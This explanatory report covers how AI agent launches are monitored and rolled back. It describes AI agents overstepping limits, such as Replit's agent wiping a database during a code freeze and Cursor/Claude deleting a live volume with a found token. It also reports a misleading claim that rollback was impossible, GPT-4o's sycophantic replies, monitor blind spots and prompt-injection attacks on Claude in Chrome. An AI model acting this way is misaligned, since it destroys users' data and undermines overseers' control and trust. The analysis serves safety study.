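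### How well the summaries held up

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which handles misuse, compared summaries with the original interactions, some from red-teaming and some from real customers. They rated whether each summary was accurate (nothing invented) and complete (nothing important left out), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". "Yes" and "Mostly" counted as good enough for a decision about harm. By that standard, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough and 98% were complete enough.

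The other 4% had major inaccuracies. For a user with 400 interactions, that would mean about 16 bad summaries. If the user were running a click farm, the other 384 would still show it. But if only one of the 400 requests were dangerous, a single bad summary could hide it. The error rate in real traffic may also differ, since Anthropic chose the sample for variety and did not publish its size. And the same model operated the computers and wrote the summaries, so a mistake it made about what it was doing might reappear in the summary.

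A monitor can summarize accurately and still make poor decisions about users. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against the reviewers' judgments and revised the summarizer's instructions to improve both, but published no figures. The measured recall was probably too high, because reviewers opened the original interactions only when the report on the user suggested a violation. If the report omitted the harm, the reviewer had no reason to look further, and the miss would have counted as a correct decision.

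### What turned up

The monitor flagged attempts to buy components and chemicals for making explosives, although the written list of harms did not explicitly cover such purchases. This is the best evidence that the method can find misuse nobody had listed. But it was a fairly easy case, because any capable language model associates explosives with danger. A new kind of fraud that looked like routine office work would be a much harder test.

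Sumers and colleagues do not identify who made these attempts. Excluding known red-teamers, the most harmful behavior they report seeing was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so the attempted purchases probably came from testers. This is not a fault in the monitor, but the episode is not evidence that customers were trying to build bombs.

They also found that Claude regularly refused requests that broke Anthropic's rules, and concluded that the existing safeguards were largely effective. The tool's weakness may also have helped, since criminals have little use for an agent that fails most of its tasks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) later described misuse of Claude models by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic did not publish how many computer-use sessions it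 had monitored, so outsiders cannot use the rule of three to estimate how common a more serious harm might still have been.

A report on one user cannot reveal a click farm spread across a hundred accounts. To find such patterns, Anthropic used a second system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio summarizes an aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and groups similar summaries from many users. A model writes a title and description for each group, and staff browse the groups for anything suspicious. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. After the October launch, Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer, and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against accounts.

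The published examples of what Clio can catch come from ordinary chat. In one, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. A report on one user could miss such coordination, but Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations.

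### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic's figures don't include the share of harmful sessions its monitor caught. The closest outside evidence comes from *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine models 52 harmful tasks to carry out on a sandboxed computer. The tasks included adding a hidden administrator account, wiping the system logs and changing the revenue figure in a company document. The agents worked by typing commands and had up to 15 steps. A program then checked the state of the machine, for instance whether the firewall was off. GPT-5 completed 42% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90%.

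Four other set-ups used language models as monitors. At each step, the monitor received the user's instruction, the agent's action and the agent's written reasoning, and judged whether the task was malicious. A flag at any step counted as a detection. On average, the monitors detected 77% of the malicious tasks. When the agents received simpler malicious requests, such as writing fake news, the same monitors detected 83% to 100% of them, depending on the agent and monitor.

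Computer tasks are harder to judge because the individual commands are ambiguous. In one task, the agent copied a user's pictures into a folder named "upload" so they could be smuggled out later. A monitor that received only the commands classified this as harmless, while one that also received the instruction and the agent's reasoning flagged it. The extra text could also cause errors. When an agent overheated a processor to force a shutdown, the monitor flagged the commands alone but classified them as a legitimate stress test when it also received the reasoning.

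The 77% measures only recall. Tian and colleagues reported no false alarm rate for the monitors, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. They also tried Anthropic's hierarchical summarization, which improved detection by up to 13%, but they showed this for only one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, with two monitors. With 52 tasks, that is five to seven more detections, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. Anthropic designed the method for click farms and other harms that build up over many sessions. The benchmark didn't test this, because each session contained one harmful task, often with an instruction that stated the bad intention openly.

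Later work took false alarms into account. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts and allowed each to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. Some of the misuse transcripts split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests within one conversation, and the better configurations flagged 93% to 96% of these. The tests differ too much to compare these rates directly with the earlier 77%. At a 10% false alarm rate, reviewers for a service with 100,000 sessions a day would receive about 10,000 harmless ones daily.

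Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor first raised a flag. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They counted a first flag as well timed only if it came between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, which here means between messages 25 and 68. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised well-timed first flags on only 33% to 50% of the split-up attacks. Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag does little harm for Anthropic's reviewers, who look at a user's record afterwards. If the monitor blocks sessions automatically, early flags will interrupt people whose requests might have been innocent.

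The best timing came from a two-stage design in which one model quotes passages from the transcript and another scores the quotes. As in hierarchical summarization, the final judgment rests on a condensed record. But compressing a user's history can lose the rare signals that matter, as *Magnet* argues (Isak and Dressman, 2026).

How well the monitor detected prompt injection depended heavily on its instructions. When a monitor that saw the whole conversation judged the intent of the tasks in it, it ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one only 52% of the time, which is about chance. When it judged the agent's latest action instead, the figure rose to 98.5%. It therefore helps that Anthropic's summaries record real-world outcomes as well as what the user wanted.

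Most of the monitors handled refusals poorly. The monitors that judged actions typically flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. In a launch like Anthropic's, where Claude regularly refused, these flags could take up much of the reviewers' time. Some would still be useful, because a person who tries to buy explosive chemicals deserves a closer look even if the agent declines to help.

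### Speed, thresholds and privacy

Human review happens after the agent has acted, so a ban can't stop delivery of chemicals the agent has already ordered. At launch, only the narrower safeguards, such as classifiers on requests, could prevent an action, and they covered only abuses Anthropic had anticipated.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to monitor a model, using a small classifier that reads its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes each token. When calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless agent transcripts, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Running it on an extra processor slowed the system's output by only 0.6%. But the researchers trained it on more than a million labeled passages of cyber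 misuse, so they first had to know what to label. Summaries can reveal a new kind of abuse, and the confirmed cases can then help train a classifier that stops it in real time. Sumers and colleagues similarly wrote that monitoring shows where automated safeguards are needed.

Anthropic has published what it monitored, what it found and what it could do to offenders. It has not disclosed what level of misuse would have led it to restrict or withdraw computer use in 2024, how many accounts it banned, or how quickly it detected and responded to misuse, including how long a flagged user waited for review. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes its monitoring methods and the channels for reporting problems, but gives no thresholds or response times. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an outside catalog, lists only Anthropic's advice to run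 the agent on a virtual machine under monitoring and shutdown procedures.

This kind of monitoring also requires a company to process a lot of private material. A screenshot from a computer-use session may include the user's email, bank balance or medical records, and often other people's messages. The summarizer processes this material from innocent and guilty users alike, even if no employee ever reads it. Anthropic applies the same access controls to the summaries as to the original text, which is sensible because a good summary of someone's activity can be as revealing as the activity itself.

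Clio's privacy protections are weaker in safety investigations. In ordinary research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts, and a model removes any group description that includes private information. Safety investigations skip both steps and can trace results back to individual accounts, because Anthropic could not otherwise find and ban offenders. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorized staff and does not punish anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone. The second rule protects innocent users from monitoring mistakes. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's existing classifiers, they found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do.

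Anthropic excludes certain accounts from Clio's safety runs, including trusted organizations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. The runs also cover only part of the traffic on Anthropic's own developer platform, while developers could also reach computer use through Amazon's and Google's clouds. If an agent caused harm in a session the runs didn't cover, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a customer complaint.

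## Two rollbacks in 2025: a ChatGPT update and a deleted database

When a release goes wrong, a software company can usually restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a chat model in ChatGPT. The incident did not involve an agent, but the rollback is unusually well documented. Three months later, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database, and restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have recovered the data.

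### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff spent the following two days monitoring early use, internal signals and users' feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

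OpenAI took up to three days to recognize the problem and only hours to apply a first remedy, because engineers can edit a system prompt much faster than they can replace a model. But OpenAI had gone from a test with a small number of users to a full release in about a day, and did most of its monitoring after the update had reached everyone.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. When one person wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. The rollback made further replies like this less likely, but it did not help anyone who had already acted on one. Georgetown Law asks how, if at all, OpenAI notified the people who had received them.

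### Why the checks passed the update

OpenAI reviewed the update with automated tests, hands-on sessions by expert testers, safety tests, and an A/B test on a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk of it for some time and OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

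A deeper problem with the A/B test was that it judged the update partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings. More users or a better control group would not have corrected this, because OpenAI was grading the model on something it had just trained the model to produce. OpenAI believes that training on these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

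Developers had also tested the individual changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic only when combined. Combinations are riskier still in agents. If an agent can both read web pages and send email, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal a user's files. Without email access, the agent would have no way to mail the files out, and if it never read strangers' text, it would be hard to hijack.

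The only warning came from some expert testers, who reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off but didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. That is easier to see in hindsight. Testers may well feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI has not published how often that happens, so outsiders can't tell how reliably their unease signals a problem.

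### What OpenAI changed

The most important change was to the launch decision. OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the review before each launch
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its automated tests and A/B tests
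- sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to users who volunteer to give feedback
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. This probably made monitoring harder, since users who don't know a product has changed are less likely to report that it got worse.

OpenAI promised to take qualitative signals seriously but did not publish a threshold for when they would delay a launch. A provider could decide, for example, that if two of its five testers object independently, it will delay the launch until someone has written a test for what bothers them. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes, so outsiders could not verify them.

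### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025, he spent nine days making an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SaaStr, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But when some queries returned empty results, the agent ran destructive commands and wiped the production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

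When Lemkin then asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, and The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback covering database changes. SaaStr's account suggests that the agent simply had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, although SaaStr itself calls the reply a deception. The false reply nearly stopped Lemkin from recovering his data. A provider can avoid this by displaying the restore option in the product after any large deletion, so that the user does not have to rely on the agent that caused the damage.

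The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it, so the agent could still do everything it could do before. SaaStr argues that the platform had no way to enforce a freeze at the time. The app also used one database for both experiments and live data, which Lemkin had not realized.

Lemkin described all this in posts on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that such a deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". According to SaaStr, Masad announced a set of fixes within 72 hours.

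### Replit's fixes

The main fix was to give each app separate development and production databases, which Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported as a beta feature. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. It can change the structure of the development database, for instance by removing a column, and the change reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags anything that might remove data and asks the user to approve it, so the agent can't destroy live data unless the user carelessly approves the change.

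Replit also let users restore an app's code, database and conversation to an earlier point with one click, and it gave the agent access to the documentation it had lacked.

The third fix was a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any. Replit (2025) launched it on September 5, seven weeks after Lemkin's post. Replit has since dropped the separate switch. Users now ask for a plan in ordinary language, and the company advises them to say explicitly when they don't want any changes made. This is convenient, but it again relies on the agent to follow an instruction. Separate databases give much stronger protection because they work even when the agent ignores instructions. If Lemkin's project had used them in July, the agent could have ignored all eleven warnings and emptied only a test database.

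### Reversible, repairable and irreversible actions

OpenAI could go back to an earlier model, and Lemkin could restore an earlier copy of his data. Many of an agent's actions leave no earlier version to restore, so before launch a provider needs to sort the agent's actions by what it would take to correct them.

| Kind of action | What it takes to put it right | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | One known step restores the earlier state | Editing a file that has a saved history; deleting a database that the host keeps for two more days |
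| Repairable | People rebuild the earlier state from other sources, at some cost and perhaps with gaps | Deleting bookings that also appear in payment records; ordering the wrong goods from a shop that gives refunds |
| Irreversible | Nothing restores the earlier state | Sending an email; revealing medical records; deleting the only copy of a photograph |

The category depends on the surrounding system as much as on the action, and it can change with time. If a Replit user deletes a production database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days, after which Replit deletes it permanently. Providers can also move an action to a safer category. For example, an email program that waits ten minutes before sending each message makes sending reversible during that time.

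In the first weeks, a provider might let an agent take reversible actions without asking but require the user's confirmation for irreversible ones. It might also cap the number of reversible actions per session, because a person can correct one wrong booking in a few minutes, but correcting ten thousand could take weeks. The cap keeps the repair manageable even if nobody notices the fault until the session ends.

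### Preparing to undo an agent's actions

An obvious precaution is to take a snapshot, a copy of the current state, before any destructive command and store it where the agent can't delete it. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had allegedly deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. The report is weak evidence because it relies on a Reddit post that no longer exists, but the mechanism is plausible. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment and followed links out of it into the live files. The incident also ruined the project's saved history, and other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup.

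Delayed deletion is useful when nobody took a snapshot. Railway, which hosts apps and databases, offers it for volumes, its units of storage. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, when a user deletes a volume, Railway schedules it for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels in that time, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently destroys the data. Two days is enough time to notice a deletion that takes a website offline, but not one that removes an archive nobody opens until the end of the month. A longer delay uses more storage and keeps data that some customers want gone.

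Agents also need credentials (passwords or digital keys that let a program use an account) that someone can revoke. Ideally, each session has its own credential, which covers only the task at hand and soon expires. Returning users to an earlier version does not necessarily stop an agent that is partway through a task, but revoking its credential prevents it from doing more damage in that account.

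Logs have to contain enough detail for someone to repair the damage an agent causes. If an agent wrongly changes 300 prices in an online shop, a log entry that reads "300 prices updated" reveals the problem, but an engineer needs the old prices to reverse it. Each entry should also identify the session and the version of the agent. If the provider later finds a fault in one version, it can trace what every session on that version changed and warn the people affected.

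Finally, the provider has to keep an earlier version ready. OpenAI had one and still needed a day to return to it. An agent's earlier version may also fail to read files or saved memories that the newer one created. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to the skills of simulated robots and checked before each upgrade whether rollback and emergency stops would still work afterwards. When a new version's behavior drifted after activation, rollback succeeded 79.8% of the time. Success rates for commercial AI agents may be quite different, but a provider that has never rehearsed a rollback has little reason to expect it to work every time.

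### Two databases deleted in 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. Although Crane had given it explicit safety rules, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume on Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

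6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that Crane said three months of reservations were gone. The backups seemed to be gone too, so he began rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. In the table's terms, he was treating the deletion as repairable. It turned out to be reversible, but only by Railway, which restored the data from separate backups it held at another site.

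Railway already delayed some deletions. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that a person who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the same request directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately. Agents often send such requests, so the protection was missing where they were most likely to need it. Railway now applies the delay to both routes.

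The token also gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. If deletion had been delayed, Crane could have canceled it himself as soon as he noticed. Revoking the token would have been too slow to stop a nine-second deletion, and returning to an earlier version of Claude or Cursor would not have restored the data.

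News coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The confession is weak evidence about what went wrong, because the agent wrote it after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation. Live Science notes that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. Railway's record of the request and the type of token is far more useful, because it shows two specific things to fix.

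The case also involved three companies, with Anthropic supplying the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the storage. Only Railway could restore the data. Replit, by contrast, ran both the agent and the database, so it could repair the damage and redesign both systems. A model provider that releases a new agentic capability will often be in Anthropic's position. It can stop the agent but depends on other companies to undo the damage.

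An earlier deletion shows the limits of asking a person for approval. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Claude Code to move a website. Fortune (2026) reported the case, and *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes it in detail. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing everything it manages. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of existing systems. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

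While Claude was doing this, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. Claude unpacked it and put the old file in place, so Terraform's list now included the live course platform. Claude then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command deleted the whole platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

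Grigorev had the chance to object, but he saw a plausible reason for the action and no list of what it would delete. A confirmation request that named the production database would have made him much more likely to catch the mistake. Deletion protection, a setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, would probably have saved the database even if he had missed the mistake. Separate credentials for the two projects would probably have saved it too. Claude had advised him to keep the projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

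He has since turned on deletion protection and stored backups outside Terraform's control. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described how an agent with access to a production server had reportedly deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage. TV4, which had commissioned the show, blamed "the human factor" rather than the AI. Whichever was at fault, a nightly test like Grigorev's would probably have revealed the broken backup before the season was deleted.

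## Claude in the browser, 2025 to 2026: widening access in steps

A provider whose agent can send email has good reason to start with few users, because restoring a backup cannot recall a sent email. Anthropic took this approach in August 2025 with Claude for Chrome (later Claude in Chrome), a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user is already logged in. The main risk is prompt injection.

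### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers to Max, a high-priced plan for individuals. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. The table combines the later announcements with Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

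| Date | Who had access | Safeguards announced | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max users | Permissions for each site, confirmation of risky actions, blocked types of site, early classifiers | To learn from real use and expand as safeguards improved |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max users | None | None |
| September 29 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Notifications when Claude needs permission | None |
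| November 24 | All Max users (beta) | Better classifiers and a revised system prompt | Greater resistance to prompt injection |
| December 18 | All paid plans (beta) | Controls for companies to restrict sites or turn the extension off | None |
| 2026, soon after an August redesign | All paid plans (general availability) | Wider screening of web content and a check on each action | Confidence in the defenses against prompt injection |

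General availability added few eligible people, because the beta had been open to every paid plan since December. The larger change was how much Claude could do without asking. In the pilot, it asked before risky actions unless the user chose an experimental autonomous mode. From November, users could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out. At general availability, Claude began approving actions automatically when a classifier classified them as safe and consistent with the user's request, although users could turn this off. The pilot also blocked financial sites, but Claude now asks for permission before opening them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

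Anthropic often added users and abilities on the same day. On September 16, it admitted ten times as many people and let Claude continue long tasks after the user switched tabs. If complaints per user had risen the following week, the cause could have been either the new users or the longer tasks. Giving the new ability to the original 1,000 users first would have made the cause easier to find.

### The test behind the first release

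Before the pilot, Anthropic measured the attack success rate, the share of attempted prompt injections that make the agent do what the attacker wants. It used 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios and ran them in autonomous mode. The new safeguards reduced the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

In one case, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails. With the safeguards in place, it recognized the message as probable phishing and did not delete the emails.

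Anthropic also tested four types of browser-specific attack, including instructions in tab titles and invisible form fields. The safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, and by the rule of three, 30 attempts without a success would be compatible with a true rate as high as 10%. It had also built safeguards specifically for these attacks, so the result is weak evidence of protection against other types.

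The attack success rate is only one part of the risk to users:

harm per session = chance of meeting an attack × chance that the attack succeeds

If 1 session in 10,000 contains an attack and 11.2% of attacks succeed, about 1 session in 90,000 ends in harm. The test does not measure how many sessions contain an attack, which depends on where people browse and how many attackers are active.

### Was 11.2% too high?

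On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to be fatally flawed. He could hardly imagine that releasing one was a good idea without completely reliable protection, and he thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary users to make good decisions about the risk. But he praised Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the dangers, and noted that the company did not recommend autonomous mode.

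Willison's objection is stronger than it looks from the percentage alone, because attackers can abandon the 89% of attacks that fail and keep reusing the ones that work. A single successful text on a popular page could affect many people.

The main arguments for the pilot are that a thousand users offer attackers little reward and that these users volunteered after reading about the risks. The default settings also required confirmation before Claude published something, made a purchase or shared personal data, whereas the 11.2% attack success rate was measured in autonomous mode. Anthropic argued that other browser agents were already appearing and that it needed real use to build better defenses.

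The people who email a volunteer have not consented to the risk, though an attacker could steal their messages too. A pilot of 1,000 people with confirmations turned on still seems defensible. The case is much weaker for a product open to every subscriber, because attackers have more to gain and many users will not have read the warnings.

OpenAI had faced the same problem seven months earlier with Operator, its own browser agent, which it also released to a limited group. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the final model was still susceptible in 23% of 31 injection scenarios, although OpenAI considered only one of the remaining failures truly concerning. OpenAI added a separate monitor that checked the screen for injections and paused the agent if it detected a possible one, to let the user decide whether to continue. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts from red-teaming and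 wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. That is about 1 in 300, so a task with 50 screens would have roughly a 15% chance of a needless pause if the errors were independent. When a red-teaming session revealed new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day. The improvement may be smaller for attacks OpenAI had not yet seen, but a monitor that engineers can update in a day is very useful in the first weeks.

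### What the preview could teach

Anthropic's internal tests could not fully reproduce real browsing, so it planned to use the pilot to find out which protections worked in practice and to collect new attacks for training its models and classifiers. It also wanted to see how people preferred to work with Claude, to design better permission controls.

The pilot was too small to check the 11.2% attack success rate. Suppose each of the 1,000 users ran three sessions a day, and 1 session in 10,000 contained an attack. In the three weeks before Anthropic expanded to 10,000 users, the pilot would have had 63,000 sessions and about six attacks. At 11.2%, fewer than one attack would have succeeded on average, even if users were never asked to confirm an action.

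*Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes how Anthropic keeps a growing library of attacks found by automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards. Anthropic had promised this process in August 2025.

But Anthropic has not published how many of these attacks came from the pilot, how many users encountered one, or whether any succeeded. It also has not explained which changes to the permission controls came from watching users. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the announcement of the August 2026 redesign, presents fewer interruptions as a benefit of automatic approval. Pilot users may well have found the confirmations tiresome, but that is a guess.

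### Why the later figures do not form a series

Anthropic used a new test for the November 2025 expansion. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each web environment. Anthropic counted only the attacks that Claude encountered. According to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, another model, Haiku 4.5, judged whether each attack had succeeded. Haiku missed almost no successful attacks but sometimes counted a failed one as successful, so the true success rates may have been lower.

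Anthropic tested the August safeguards and the new ones against this same attacker, so the comparison is fair. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the August safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The August safeguards had halved the success rate on the August test but made hardly any difference against this attacker.

Almost every attack in Anthropic's automated browser test eventually failed against newer models. Anthropic then worked with professional red-teamers to find stronger attacks and built 129 new environments, with ten attempts in each. A program inside each environment checked whether the attack had succeeded. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results from these environments for models running in Claude Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks.

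| Test | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| August 2025, four browser-specific attack types | Pilot version | 35.7% | 0% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, 129 environments | Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% |
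| 2026, 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026, 129 environments in Cowork | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026, 129 environments in Cowork | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| General availability, red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards from November 2025) |
| General availability, red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

Opus 4.5's measured attack success rate depended heavily on the test. With the safeguards available in November 2025, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time on that month's test and 16.7% of the time on the one Anthropic used at general availability. The rate was probably higher mainly because the red-teamers' attacks were stronger in the later test. Anthropic had also changed the judge and let the model reason at length before acting, which it had not done in November. Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards and the unprotected pilot both had a rate of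 23.6%, but on different tests, so the matching figures don't mean they were equally safe.

The safeguards also changed between tests. Opus 4.8's attack success rate fell from 0.5% to 0.08% (one success in 1,290 attempts) because the July run used auto mode. In auto mode, an attack has to get past both probes, which are small classifiers that look for injections in what Claude reads, and another classifier that checks what Claude is about to do.

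Attempts in the same environment are not independent, so the upper limit for Opus 5's impressive 0% result is calculated from the number of environments. That limit is about 2.3% for attacks of this kind, using the rule of three. Fable 5, a newer model, had an attack success rate of 0.3% at general availability with both classifiers running. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

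### Flaws outside the test

All these tests measure whether text on a page can deceive the model. An attacker can also exploit ordinary software flaws in the extension, and outside researchers found several after the published rates had fallen.

The security company Koi reported the first of these flaws on December 26, 2025, eight days after Anthropic opened the beta to all paid plans. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* explains that any website could send Claude instructions that appeared to come from the user, who only had to visit the page. Anthropic confirmed the report the next day and fixed the extension on January 15. According to Koi, the extension had more than 3 million users.

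On April 27, 2026, another security company, LayerX, reported that other browser extensions could give Claude instructions. Anthropic replied that it already knew about this. It released an update on May 6, but LayerX found that the update only partly fixed the problem.

Manifold Security reported a related flaw on May 21. Another extension could simulate a user's click and start one of nine preset tasks, including one that reads the user's Gmail. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports Manifold's criticism that the earlier fix limited what other extensions could request but not which extensions could make requests. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version released on July 7 and confirmed that the flaw was still there. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report, saying an earlier one covered the same underlying problem. As of July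 14, 54 days after the report, Anthropic had not patched the flaw.

With the default settings at the time, the user had to approve the task, but in the mode that let Claude act without asking, the task ran immediately. The flaw did not depend on which Claude model was running, so a more resistant model would not have fixed it. The later check on Claude's actions might not stop this kind of attack either. It compares each action with what the user asked for, and if the extension treats a simulated click as a real one, reading the user's email will appear to match the request.

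The researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do, but their disclosures did not describe any real victims. Their work is a reason for a provider to include outside security reports in its monitoring after launch.

### Did a published number decide any expansion?

Anthropic never published an attack success rate at which it would expand access. In August 2025, it wanted its rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. Three weeks later, it gave ten times as many users access without publishing a new result. It said the November improvements "informed" its decision to open the beta to all Max users, but warned that a 1% rate was still a meaningful risk. The December release notes give no rate. The test results clearly mattered to Anthropic, and it may have had internal thresholds, but outsiders can't check whether any result would have stopped an expansion.

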